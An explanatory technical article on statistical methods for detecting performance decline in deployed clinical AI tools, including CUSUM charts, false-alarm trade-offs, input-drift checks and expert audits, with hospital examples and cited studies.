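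Without the floor at zero, a long run of good results would push the total far down, and if the tool then degraded, its bad results would have to bring the total all the way back up before triggering an alarm. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, show this effect by simulating a surgeon whose patients die at the expected rate of 10% until six die in a row. Just after the sixth death, the CUSUM was over its limit in every simulation, while a popular chart with no floor was over its limit in 32%.

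### Where the delay formula comes from

After the decline, 15% of cases add 0.405 and 85% subtract 0.057, so the average case adds 0.0122. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which measures how much evidence of the change one case provides. For an error rate that moves from p₀ to p₁:

KL = p₁ ln(p₁ / p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two rates is zero if they are equal and grows as they move apart. A total that starts at zero and gains KL per case needs about h / KL cases to reach the threshold h.

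The threshold depends on how many false alarms the owner will accept. The false-alarm interval is the average time the chart runs before it raises an alarm when nothing has changed. Converting the scores back into ratios connects this interval to h. A wrong recommendation multiplies a £1 stake by 1.5, and a right one multiplies it by 0.944. While the tool is healthy, the average multiplier is 0.10 × 1.5 + 0.90 × 0.944 = 1, so this is a fair bet. A fair bet that starts at £1 has at most a 1 in e^h chance of reaching £e^h (e is about 2.718), because otherwise its average value would exceed £1.

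Each climb of the total from zero is a bet of this kind. It therefore takes at least e^h climbs, on average, to produce a false alarm, and every climb lasts at least one case. The false-alarm interval is then at least e^h cases, so an owner who wants a given interval can set h to its logarithm. This gives the formula:

delay in cases ≈ ln(false-alarm interval in cases) / KL

*Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022) gives the full proof. The formula describes the worst case, in which the total is at zero when the decline begins. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) reviews theorems showing that, when the false-alarm interval is long, no method with the same interval can have a noticeably shorter worst-case delay, even if it is given both exact error rates. A faster alarm therefore requires more cases, more informative cases or more false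 alarms.

### One false alarm a year

The hospital's tool makes 100 recommendations a day, so one false alarm a year is one per 36,500 cases, and ln(36,500) is 10.5. If the error rate rises from 10% to 15%, the delay is 10.5 / 0.0122, or about 859 cases. The table also covers a larger increase and a smaller hospital with five cases a day.

| Error rate | Cases a day | KL | Delay by the formula | Finer estimate |
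|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 15% | 100 | 0.0122 | 859 cases, 8.6 days | 4 days |
| 10% to 20% | 100 | 0.0444 | 237 cases, 2.4 days | 1.4 days |
| 10% to 15% | 5 | 0.0122 | 614 cases, 123 days | 36 days |

These delays begin after the 14-day outcome lag. In the larger hospital, an alarm for the decline to 15% would come about 23 days after the tool got worse. By then the tool would have made about 113 extra wrong recommendations, 43 of them during the detection delay. In the smaller hospital the detection delay is 14 times as long, but the tool makes only 31 extra errors in that time, because the chart needs a certain number of cases however long they take to arrive.

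The last column is shorter because the formula sets the threshold too high. The argument above counts every climb as a single case and leaves out that most climbs fall back to zero at once. With a threshold of 10.5, the hospital would actually have a false alarm about once a century. Steiner and Woodall give an example of the same gap. Their chart for a surgeon with 5% expected mortality has a limit of 2.9, which guarantees at least 18 patients between false alarms, but the actual interval is about 1,300.

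Pepelyshev and Polunchenko (2015), in *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods*, give more accurate formulas for the interval and the delay. The finer estimates use corrections of this kind, which lower the hospital's threshold to about 5.9. The simple formula overestimates the delay, so an owner can use it to check whether a chart is worth setting up. The threshold should come from the finer formulas or from simulation.

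### How many false alarms to accept

Lowering the threshold makes the alarm faster but causes more false alarms. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data whose average rises slightly after the 500th observation, too little to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, the chart detected the change 60 observations later. With a threshold of 1, it raised a false alarm at observation 112.

The delay grows with the logarithm of the interval between false alarms, so making false alarms much rarer adds little delay. In the larger hospital, going from one false alarm a year to one every ten years adds 1.9 days. Allowing one a month instead of one a year shortens the delay by about two days.

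Gaining those two days isn't worthwhile if staff start to ignore the alarms. Suppose the tool degrades once every two years. With one false alarm a year, two of every three alarms are false. With one a month, 24 of every 25 are false, and staff will reasonably come to expect alarms to be false. If they dismiss a true alarm and reset the chart, the total starts again from zero. An owner who investigates only one alarm in four therefore waits four times as long on average, about 34 days instead of 8.6.

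An average of one false alarm a year can also mislead people, because false alarms come at irregular times and the chance of at least one in any given year is about 63%. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, think clinicians find it hard to choose a suitable average, so they suggest setting the probability of a false alarm over a fixed period instead. The analyst simulates many healthy histories, records the highest total each one reaches, and picks the threshold that only 5% of them exceed. For the larger hospital, a 5% risk over a year equals an average interval of about 19 years between false alarms, and it adds 2.4 days to the delay.

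Free software can run these simulations. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) gives the example of a hospital with one operation a day and a 5% risk of a false alarm over a year. The software simulates 200 hospitals by default, so the threshold depends on the worst ten or so, and an owner should simulate more hospitals.

### What averages hide

Degradation often affects only some patients. Suppose the error rate rises from 10% to 15% for a tenth of the hospital's patients, perhaps those from one clinic whose laboratory changed a code. The overall rate then rises only to 10.5%. The evidence from each case is roughly proportional to the square of the rise, so a rise one-tenth as large provides about one-ninetieth as much evidence.

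The overall chart tuned to 15% is nearly useless here because its total still tends to fall at 10.5%. A chart tuned to exactly 10.5% does better but is still slow. The alternative is a separate chart for the affected group, which has ten cases a day.

| Chart | Delay by the formula | Finer estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Overall chart, tuned to 10.5% | 767 days | 88 days |
| Chart for the affected group, one false alarm a year | 67 days | 23 days |
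| Chart for the affected group, one false alarm every ten years | 86 days | 41 days |

The last row matters because the owner doesn't know in advance which group will be affected. If the hospital divides its patients into ten equal groups and each group's chart has one false alarm a year, staff will get ten a year. To keep the total at one, each chart can have only one every ten years, which adds about 19 days to the delay.

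Dividing patients into many more groups becomes impractical. With 100 groups of one patient a day and the same total of one false alarm a year, each chart would still need 859 cases, which would take more than two years to collect. By the finer estimate, it would need over a year. The owner would do better to keep the overall chart, which detects a fault fastest when everyone is affected, and add a few charts for groups where a fault is plausible or particularly harmful.

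The useful groups may be defined by equipment rather than by patient characteristics. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical hospital whose program for detecting bleeding in the brain gets worse. Separating the results by scanner shows that the decline affects only one machine and began after a software upgrade to it.

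An owner with many charts can limit the share of alarms that are false, called the false discovery rate, instead of the number of false alarms. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, recommend methods that control this rate as results arrive. This approach suits an owner with the staff to investigate several alarms at once. They still consider identifying which groups a decline has affected an open problem.

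### Yearly reviews and continuous charts

Many owners check their systems on fixed dates instead. Brady and colleagues, writing for five radiology societies in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand, advise re-evaluating every AI model at least once a year. They recommend more frequent checks where a failure would put patients at greater risk, and another check whenever the manufacturer releases a new version.

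The societies acknowledge that periodic checks delay correction. A decline can begin at any time, so with a yearly review, an average of six months passes before anyone looks at the first usable evidence. That delay would mean about 900 extra wrong recommendations in the larger hospital, compared with 43 for the CUSUM under the simple formula. A monthly review would cut the average wait to 15 days.

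When there are plenty of cases, more frequent reviews can detect a decline almost as quickly as a CUSUM. The hospital could count errors once a week and investigate if it found 87 or more among 700 recommendations. This would also cause about one false alarm a year, and it would detect the rise in the error rate to 15% after about seven days on average, compared with four for the CUSUM by the finer estimate. A team without a statistician might reasonably prefer the weekly count.

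Neither method is fast when there are few cases. German hospitals send each year's performance data to a regulator by the end of the following February, and according to Hubig and colleagues, up to a year and a half can pass between an event and any intervention. They tested CUSUM charts as a quicker alternative, using simulated hospitals with 7, 42 or 105 relevant patients a year. Charts for the large hospitals could work well when the outcome was common, but most charts had little chance of detecting a decline within the year, and most of those for the smallest hospitals raised no alarm. By the finer estimate, a chart with 105 cases a year and one false alarm every ten years would take about 17 months to detect a rise in poor outcomes from 10% to 15%.

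The obvious remedy is to combine cases from several sites. Brady and colleagues favour doing this through shared registries for hospitals that use the same model. A pooled chart would reveal a fault in the model sooner, but it would make a fault at one hospital harder to detect, just as an overall average does for a fault in one group. The societies also warn that continuous monitoring is too expensive for most institutions to build alone and doesn't suit every model. It works best where a radiologist's report can stand in for the right answer soon after the program reads the scan.

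### Checking constantly without more false alarms

Ordinary significance tests do not suit constant checking. An analyst who tests each week's results at the usual 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. The CUSUM avoids this problem because the owner sets its threshold for continuous use, but it needs an accurate value for the healthy error rate.

The healthy rate is easy to get slightly wrong, because an estimate from 1,000 past cases has a margin of error of about two percentage points. If the hospital's healthy rate is really 11% and the owner enters 10%, a chart meant to have one false alarm a year will have about five.

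Newer sequential tests need less exact knowledge. Wang and Xie describe e-detectors, which Shin and colleagues introduced in 2022. Suppose the owner uses the fair bet from the delay formula, betting £1 on every new case and leaving all earlier winnings in the pot. Each wrong recommendation multiplies the pot by 1.5 and each right one by 0.944. While the tool is healthy, the pot is worth on average what the owner has put in, £1 per case. If the alarm sounds when the pot reaches £36,500, the owner must on average have put in at least £36,500 by then, so the false-alarm interval is at least 36,500 cases.

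The same argument works for any healthy error rate up to 10%, since a lower rate only makes the bets worse for the owner. The errors don't have to be independent either, as long as the chance of an error, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds 10%. Staff can look at the pot as often as they like without increasing the number of false alarms. But if the healthy rate is 11%, the guarantee fails here too, so a cautious owner should set the limit a little above the best estimate.

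This bet is the older Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, and e-detectors extend the idea to data that fit no standard formula. Its threshold is easier to set than the CUSUM's. The last wrong recommendation can multiply the pot by at most 1.5, so the real false-alarm interval lies between a year and about 18 months. The simple CUSUM rule was wrong by a factor of 100. Pepelyshev and Polunchenko report that the procedure has the shortest possible average delay if the owner restarts it after every false alarm and the real change comes much later. In their test on share prices, it did slightly better than the CUSUM.

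If the owner has no reliable baseline, *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (Ross, Tasoulis and Adams, 2012) describes a method that compares the tool with its own record. After each new outcome, the method splits the whole sequence at every possible point and tests whether errors are more common after the split than before. In simulations it performed about as well as a CUSUM given the correct error rates before and after the change. It can't detect that a tool was already bad at launch, because there is no better period to compare with.

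### Which measure to chart

The simplest chart for a system that gives yes-or-no recommendations tracks whether each one was right, but an overall error rate mixes mistakes of different importance. If 1% of the hospital's recommendations are missed sepsis cases and 9% are false alerts, a doubling of missed cases raises the overall error rate only from 10% to 11%. A chart tuned to that change would take about 41 days to detect it by the finer estimate, while a chart of missed cases alone would take about ten. The owner should therefore chart the most harmful error separately, provided someone follows up enough patients without alerts to find the missed cases.

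A risk score needs a different chart, because sepsis in a patient with a 60% predicted risk is not evidence of a fault. Steiner and Woodall recommend the risk-adjusted CUSUM, which scores each outcome against the patient's expected risk. If the owner uses the system's own prediction as the expected risk, the chart tests calibration. The chart is set to detect a doubling of the odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability of no event. A patient who develops sepsis adds 0.644 to the total if their predicted risk was 5%, and 0.288 if it was 50%. The owner can keep a second total to detect outcomes better than predicted, which might mean that treatment is working or that outcomes have stopped reaching the database.

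AUROC is harder to chart. Feng and colleagues point out that an average error can be updated with each patient, but AUROC needs a batch because it compares patients with one another. Small batches give poor estimates. For a model with an AUROC of 0.80, a batch of 500 patients, 50 with sepsis, gives a margin of error of about ±0.08, so a fall to 0.75 could easily go unnoticed.

The owner must also decide how large a decline matters. Dolin and colleagues suggest testing whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount, rather than whether it has changed at all. With enough cases, a chart will flag differences too small to affect anyone's care, and investigating those wastes as much staff time as a false alarm.

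### Monitoring in practice

Few owners do this systematically. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after launch. Feng and colleagues wrote in 2022 that very few studies had tested continuous monitoring on streams of medical data, and that most of these used simulations or a single private dataset. Charts should achieve the delays calculated above if the assumptions hold, but hospitals have little experience to check them against.

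*Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes two years of monitoring Control Tower, a Mayo Clinic model that predicts which inpatients need palliative care (care focused on comfort and symptoms). The model makes about 80,000 predictions a day from 126 pieces of information about each patient. Four data scientists took monthly turns checking it every Monday and Thursday, usually for five to ten minutes. On that schedule, the average delay between a visible fault appearing and the next check is just under two days.

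The team could not chart errors because it never collected the outcomes. It had planned to record which patients received palliative care, but this required a separate data feed, and other work took priority. Instead, the team compared the last two weeks of predictions and inputs with the data used to build the model. The predictions stayed fairly stable, but this did not show whether they were still right, so a shift in the relationship between inputs and outcomes could have gone unnoticed.

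The checks did reveal technical faults. The published log has 14 sample entries from 2019 to 2023, mostly about databases that stopped responding, server problems and software updates. In one case, the recorded number of troponin tests (blood tests for heart damage) gradually fell because the hospital had adopted a new laboratory code that the model didn't recognise. The team fixed this by linking the new code to the old input. The log can't show how common technical faults are compared with other kinds, since the team had no way to detect other kinds.

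Team members also disagreed about what needed a response. One person might dismiss a 5% shift in an input while another wanted immediate action. They settled such questions by email. The researchers recommend agreeing in advance on the smallest shift that requires action, and they mention control charts as a way of setting that limit.

Repairs sometimes took longer than detection. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Mayo furloughed some of its IT staff, and technical faults that they normally fixed the same day took up to a week to repair. The data scientists had time to find the faults but could not repair the hospital's databases themselves.

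Another hospital has monitored a model that predicts whether cancer patients will need emergency care within 30 days. *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* reports that the model's accuracy in live use stayed consistent with its accuracy in development. The team collected the outcomes, but each took 30 days to arrive, so it also tracked measures of the data and the model's behaviour that were available sooner.

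## Choosing earlier signals when outcomes are late

In the hypothetical hospital, an alarm based on outcomes comes about 23 days after the tool gets worse, and 14 of those days are outcome lag. No chart can shorten that lag, whatever its threshold. Early signals avoid it because they are available before anyone knows the outcomes. Some take almost no extra effort because the system already records the data, while others require a second model or hours of an expert's time. It makes sense for a supervisor to start with the signals that take the least effort, but these also miss the most.

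According to Okunola's *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, US and European authorities call for monitoring but do not specify how to detect a decline in performance. This leaves the choice of signal to the system's owner.

### Missing and late inputs

The simplest check is whether the system received its data. For each recommendation, software counts the missing inputs and records how old the others were. This matters because many models still give an ordinary-looking score when data are missing, so operators have no reason to doubt it. The model that predicts emergency visits by cancer patients, for instance, sets a missing input to zero and calculates the score as usual.

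In May 2022 that model made far fewer predictions than usual for two weeks. The average predicted risk also dropped, and the inputs suddenly looked very different from the training data. The team found that the hospital's record system had stopped sending some of the data, and fixed the connection. *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* adds that a team monitoring only the model's accuracy would probably have missed the problem. Each outcome took 30 days to arrive, and the team's rule called for an investigation after two bad weeks in a row, so a drop in accuracy could not have triggered an investigation for about six weeks. The model was running silently at the time, so no clinician acted on the faulty scores.

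Inputs can also be late from the first day of use. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that performance may change when a model moves from research data to live records, partly because data become available at different times. A researcher who extracts last year's records finds every blood result in place, but a live model may have to predict before the laboratory has finished testing the sample.

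Kopanitsa examined whether missing and late data accompany a real decline in performance. The study followed four clinical systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions in that time, and nobody changed the models or their thresholds. Kopanitsa compared each system's performance before launch, in its first six months of use and after that.

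| System and what it predicts | Usual outcome lag | Calibration slope: before launch, first 6 months, later | AUROC: before launch, first 6 months, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration | 24 to 72 hours | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 |
| B: sepsis | 3 to 14 days | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 |
| C: diagnosis | 2 to 8 weeks | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 |
| D: harm within 30 days of a scan | 7 to 30 days | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 |

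System A's AUROC fell by only 0.04 in total, but its risk estimates became much less reliable. Its calibration intercept, which shows whether predictions are too high or too low overall, went from 0.02 to −0.36. If the slope and intercept come from the same fitted line, patients with a predicted risk of 80% were by then deteriorating about 65% of the time, and those with a predicted risk of 2% about 4% of the time. Of the four systems, System D had the largest drop in AUROC and the smallest drop in calibration slope. An owner should therefore chart both AUROC and calibration once outcomes arrive.

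Kopanitsa then looked for changes that accompanied the falling calibration slopes. On a standardized scale where zero means no association, missing inputs scored −0.42 for System A, −0.38 for B, −0.24 for C and −0.21 for D. Changes in patient demographics scored between −0.03 and −0.06, indistinguishable from zero. In Systems A and B, the missing data were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and incomplete clinical notes. Late data were also associated with worse calibration in every system except C. Only A and B recorded how often staff acknowledged or overrode alerts, and these rates had almost no association with the falling slopes.

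Missing and late data increased before or alongside the decline in calibration, so they could have served as a warning. But this observational study of one organisation doesn't prove that the missing data caused the decline. Each system provided at most 24 monthly data points, and anything that grew steadily over two years would seem related to a slope that fell steadily. Kopanitsa's pooled analysis allowed for the passage of time, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

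Staff also acted on the predictions, and successful treatment can make a model look less well calibrated. The slope fell furthest in Systems A and B, which prompted ward staff to act, while C and D only made their results available to doctors already reviewing a case. Successful treatment may therefore explain part of the decline. Kopanitsa acknowledges that treatment can distort outcomes, and recommends early signals partly because the system records them before staff respond.

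Counting missing inputs doesn't reveal data that arrive on time but mean something different. For example, the records of varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes were complete but still stopped the alert about quitting smoking.

### Shifted inputs and scores

The next step is to check whether the data have changed. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 sources, explain that teams commonly use shifts in inputs and predictions as a substitute for performance when outcomes are unavailable. One popular measure is the population stability index, or PSI. The owner sorts cases into bands, for example by risk score, and compares each band's share of cases now with its share in an earlier period:

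PSI = the sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The share of patients who set off a sepsis alert at 24 US hospitals rose from 9% to 21% in the weeks around their first COVID-19 case. With only two bands, alert and no alert, the population stability index (PSI) is 0.12 × ln(21/9) − 0.12 × ln(79/91), or about 0.12. Many firms treat a PSI above 0.2 as a significant shift, so under that rule a more than twofold rise in alerts would not have counted as significant. Dividing the scores into more bands could have raised the PSI but not lowered it. Still, the example shows how arbitrary the limit is, and Solozobov notes that it has no theoretical basis.

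The limit can also be too sensitive. In a companion study, Solozobov trained a model on LendingClub's loans from 2008 and monitored it on the company's loans up to 2018. The PSI of the inputs was above 0.5 in every year from 2009, and the combined alarm stayed at its highest level from 2011 onwards, so the model's owner could not have used it to detect new problems during those eight years. The study was a deliberate stress test, and a lender would normally update its model in that time. But false alarms also occur in ordinary use. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every statistical test found a significant shift, but none of the shifts mattered in practice.

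An owner can avoid a permanent alarm by comparing each month with the one before instead of with the launch period. But a slow change may never be large enough in any one month to cross the limit. The Boston hospital's thyroid alert faded this way. A safer approach is to make both comparisons and base the limits on the ordinary variation in healthy months.

### What inputs cannot reveal

Solozobov tested monitors of this kind on 590,540 online payments from a public dataset, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple model on the first 30 days, then used the monitors to track its scores, its uncertainty and 52 inputs over five further 30-day periods. The test was run once on the real data and again with three artificial changes, each growing stronger with each period.

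Solozobov created the input shift by adding random noise to three of the inputs, and the relationship shift by relabelling a growing share of the frauds as legitimate payments while leaving the inputs unchanged. A mixed scenario combined noise with changed labels. The table also gives the model's F1 in the last period. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of frauds the model catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

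| Artificial change | Model's F1 in the last period | Periods in which the monitors detected it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.142 | Not applicable |
| Input shift | 0.123 | 5 of 5 |
| Input shift and changed labels | 0.041 | 5 of 5 |
| Relationship shift, same inputs | 0.008 | 0 of 5 |

The monitors detected every change except the most damaging one, for which they gave the same readings as if nothing had changed. The relabelling itself caused some of the fall in F1, because it left only 0.2% of payments marked as fraud and F1 tends to be low when fraud is very rare. Even so, the model was much less useful by the end.

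This was certain before the experiment began, because the monitors use only the inputs and the scores, and the model always gives the same inputs the same score. If the distribution of inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of anything calculated from them. In the earlier calibration example, the scores were the same in both years, but the number of actual cases rose from 50 to 80. A program that receives only the patients' data receives the same data in both years, so it is no more likely to raise an alarm in the second. If it raises one false alarm a year on a healthy system, it will also take about a year to raise an alarm after a relationship shift, and that alarm will be due to chance.

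A more sophisticated monitor has the same problem. The owner has to add information, such as outcomes, an expert's judgement or another input that does change. For example, if a hospital adopts new guidelines for low blood pressure, a count of the treatments doctors order would probably change.

Some changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes are deliberate. Fraudsters try to make their payments look like ordinary ones, and if they succeed, the change does not show up in the inputs. Solozobov concludes that an owner must assume monitors will miss such changes and must check real outcomes regularly.

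Input shifts were easy to detect in this test, so the perfect detection is less impressive than it looks. The added noise pushed the input measure far off Solozobov's scale, and Solozobov compared each disturbed period with an undisturbed copy of the same period, which a real owner doesn't have. The monitors' readings also didn't show how harmful a shift was. In the loan study, Solozobov added the same noise with and without changing the outcomes, and every monitor gave the same readings both times.

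### Estimating performance from the model's own confidence

If a model's probabilities are accurate, the owner can use them to estimate how many of its recommendations are right. Suppose the hospital sends an alert for every patient whose score is above 0.15. In year 1 of the calibration example, the 100 patients with a score of 0.40 get alerts, and about 40 of those alerts should be correct. Of the 100 patients with a score of 0.10, about 90 should not need an alert. The estimate is therefore 130 correct recommendations out of 200, or 65%, and ten missed cases.

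This method shows the effect of an input shift immediately. If 150 patients have a score of 0.40 and only 50 have a score of 0.10, the estimate falls to 60 + 45 = 105 correct recommendations, or 52.5%. The PSI would show that the mix of patients had changed, but not how much the change affects accuracy.

In year 2 the scores are the same as in year 1, so the estimate is still ten missed cases, although 20 actually occur. Actual accuracy rises to 70% because more of the alerts are correct, even though the hospital misses twice as many patients. An owner should therefore estimate missed cases and false alerts separately.

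*Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a model's average confidence is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy and gets closer to the true value as cases accumulate. In the paper's tests on artificial data with input shifts, this simple average beat more complex methods in many cases, though the best method varied a great deal from case to case. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) states two main assumptions, that the scores are calibrated probabilities and that the relationship between inputs and outcomes has not changed. In its early tests on other real data, the estimates were less accurate when that relationship had changed.

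Many modern models fail the first assumption from the start because they are overconfident. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) point out that models trained mostly on healthy patients, for example, tend to be too sure of the common answer and not sure enough of the rare one. Their software, MOVAL, combines several measures of confidence and corrects the confidence for each class of answer separately, using cases with known answers from the original site. In 6,572 test settings across six tasks, it cut estimation error by 43% in real-world classification and by more than half in tasks such as outlining a lesion on a scan. It is designed mainly for changes in how images are taken, such as a new scanner, and does not protect against a relationship shift.

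Kopanitsa's results are a reason for caution even when a model starts out well calibrated. Calibration usually declined before AUROC, so the estimates would have gone wrong early. Among 100 patients to whom System A gave an 80% risk, the method would have predicted 80 correct alerts when about 65 were correct. The owner can limit this error by recalibrating the scores whenever a new batch of outcomes arrives. The estimate then has to cover only the cases whose outcomes are still unknown.

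### Disagreement with a second model

Another option is to run a second model on the same cases and count how often the two disagree. If both models in the hospital are wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of yes-or-no recommendations. If the first model's error rate rises to 15%, they disagree on 22%. By the simple delay formula, a chart of disagreements that gives one false alarm a year would detect this rise in about 20 days, compared with about 23 days when waiting for outcomes. By the finer estimate, the delays are about 8 and 18 days.

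Two models' errors are rarely independent. Models that learned from the same hospital's records will tend to miss the same patients, and if a laboratory changes a code that both use, both may fail without disagreeing more often. The second model also costs money to run and maintain, and Solozobov adds that teams may take weeks or months to retrain it.

Solozobov rates disagreement as moderately good at revealing relationship shifts, but this depends on the second model. A second model that has not changed since launch and uses the same inputs also calculates its answers from those inputs alone, so the argument above applies to it too. Disagreement can reveal a relationship shift only if the second model has learned from more recent outcomes or receives data that the first doesn't. A lender that retrains a second model every month on the newest repayments would have some protection, although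 those repayments are on loans it made long ago.

Guan and colleagues describe a variation in which a separate model learns to predict where the main model will make mistakes, and the owner gets an alert when too many cases look error-prone. This makes good use of past errors, such as the main model's long-standing trouble with blurred scans, but it can't help with a kind of error that did not exist when the separate model was trained.

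A system's owner can detect a vendor's unannounced update by submitting the same set of old cases every week and counting the answers that have changed. Guan and colleagues cite a test in which researchers gave GPT-4 the same radiology exam questions again after several months, and it chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Language models can vary their answers even without an update, so the owner first needs to measure how often answers differ when the same questions are repeated on the same day. This method also cannot detect changes in the patients, because the cases stay the same.

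### A nearer outcome

If the real outcome takes too long, an earlier one may stand in for it. A model that predicts whether patients will survive for 30 days can be checked against deaths in the first five. Suppose 10% of patients die within 30 days, and 40% of those deaths happen by day five. If the 30-day death rate rises to 15% while the forecasts and the 40% share stay the same, the five-day rate rises from 4% to 6%.

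Deaths within five days are rarer than deaths within 30 days, so each patient provides less evidence. By the simple formula, a chart needs about 23 days of data on five-day deaths, compared with nine days for 30-day deaths. But the first results arrive after five days instead of 30, so the alarm comes 28 days after the change instead of 39. The finer estimate is 14 days instead of 34.

An earlier outcome can reveal a relationship shift, which a monitor of inputs cannot, provided the shift affects early results. It becomes misleading if the link between the early and late outcomes changes. Suppose a new drug keeps half of the patients who would have died in the first five days alive a little longer, but they still die by day 30. Early deaths fall from 4% to 2%, and an owner who assumes they are 40% of 30-day deaths will wrongly conclude that the 30-day rate has halved. Fraud reports have a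 similar weakness, because customers may start to report fraud faster. Solozobov also warns that the frauds people notice early may differ from those they notice late.

In radiology, the doctor's report, written soon after the scan, can serve as an earlier signal. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a method by Coombs and colleagues, who use a language model to extract diagnoses from radiology reports and compare them with the imaging program's results. Staff then investigate any disagreements. The method can check more scans than any team of reviewers could, but the language model makes mistakes and the reports are incomplete. *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (2026) found almost no agreement between labels taken from reports and experts' own readings of chest X-rays for signs of an enlarged heart, mainly because the reports often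 didn't mention the condition.

Label errors matter most when a disease is rare, an issue that *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) examines by simulation, among other questions. If 20 of 1,000 scans show bleeding in the brain, a language model that reads 95% of reports correctly will label 19 of those cases as bleeding, along with 49 healthy patients. An imaging program that catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients will flag only about 20 of those 68, so its owner will think it catches 29% of cases. If the program later catches only 80% of real cases, the measured figure falls to about 26%, so a ten-point decline looks like about three points.

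### Auditing a random sample

The owner can also have software draw a random sample of cases each day for experts to review. An expert should decide what the right recommendation would have been before seeing the system's answer, since people tend to be swayed by it. The sample must include patients for whom the system raised no alert, or the audit will never find a missed case.

An audit examines fewer cases than the outcome chart but doesn't have to wait for outcomes. The table compares the two when the hospital's error rate rises from 10% to 15%, assuming one false alarm a year and experts who always judge cases correctly within a day.

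| Method | Time to alarm by the formula | Finer estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the outcomes of all 100 cases a day | 23 days | 18 days |
| Audit 20 cases a day | 36 days | 14 days |
| Audit 50 cases a day | 16 days | 7 days |

By the formula, auditing 20 cases a day is slower than waiting for outcomes, and the hospital would have to audit about 34 a day to detect the problem as quickly. By the finer estimate, it would need only about 15. The smaller audit might therefore save a few days or none. The larger audit is clearly faster, but if each review takes ten minutes, it takes more than eight hours of an expert's time every day. It raises the alarm 7 to 11 days sooner, which prevents 35 to 55 extra wrong recommendations each time the tool degrades.

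That is probably a poor use of a doctor's time if the outcome lag is only two weeks. Where diagnoses take eight weeks to confirm, the same outcome chart would take about 65 days by the formula, and even the 20-case audit would nearly halve that. The case for auditing is stronger still if many outcomes never arrive, because an expert can examine a patient whom nobody sent for testing. This doesn't work for every missing outcome, since an expert can't know whether a refused applicant would have repaid a loan.

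Experts also make mistakes. If the reviewers are right only 90% of the time, the share of recommendations they mark as wrong rises from 18% to 22%, as in the example with two models. The 50-case audit then takes 38 days instead of 16 by the formula, and 14 instead of seven by the finer estimate. An owner with a fixed number of expert hours may do better with fewer, more careful reviews.

Audits can also miss a fault that affects only some patients. A random daily sample of 50 would include only about five patients from a clinic that treats a tenth of them, and by the formula, a chart for the clinic would then take about 123 days to detect the fault. The auditor could instead review all ten of the clinic's daily patients and 40 from elsewhere, as long as the overall error rate weights each group by its true size.

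Sending experts only the suspicious cases, such as those where two models disagree, finds more errors per hour but can't measure how many errors there are in the cases that looked fine. Yamagishi (2026), in *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, used a language model to label 24,434 chest scan reports, and its labels matched the existing ones 96.4% of the time. Radiologists settled the disagreements and also labelled 100 randomly chosen reports by hand, which made it possible to find errors that both sets of labels shared.

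Signals that don't require expert labels can help decide when to audit more. Guan and colleagues describe a system that asks experts for labels after it detects a shift in the data. The hospital could normally review 10 cases a day and increase to 50 when inputs go missing or scores shift. It should keep the routine sample, because a change in how inputs relate to outcomes wouldn't trigger the larger review if the inputs stayed the same.

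### Judging the reasoning instead of the result

An auditor can judge whether the system had good grounds for its recommendation without working out the right answer. This means checking whether the system used the right data, whether the data were current, and whether the recommendation followed from them.

Reviewing the reasoning behind recommendations is useful mainly because a good recommendation can have a bad result. If 100 patients each have a 10% risk of sepsis and the system correctly advises against antibiotics for all of them, about ten will still develop it. A reviewer who knows only the results will count those ten cases as failures, but one who checks the reasoning will not. Treatment can also distort a review of the outcomes, but not a review of the reasoning.

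Checking the reasoning can also find technical faults quickly. Suppose a laboratory changes a code and one input disappears for 5% of patients. A reviewer who compares the system's data with the medical records for 20 cases a day will find an affected patient within a day on average, and one clear example may be enough to start an investigation. A chart of wrong results would need hundreds of cases to reveal the same fault. At the child-welfare hotline, where database queries wrongly returned zeros, comparing the tool's inputs with the county's records could have exposed the error.

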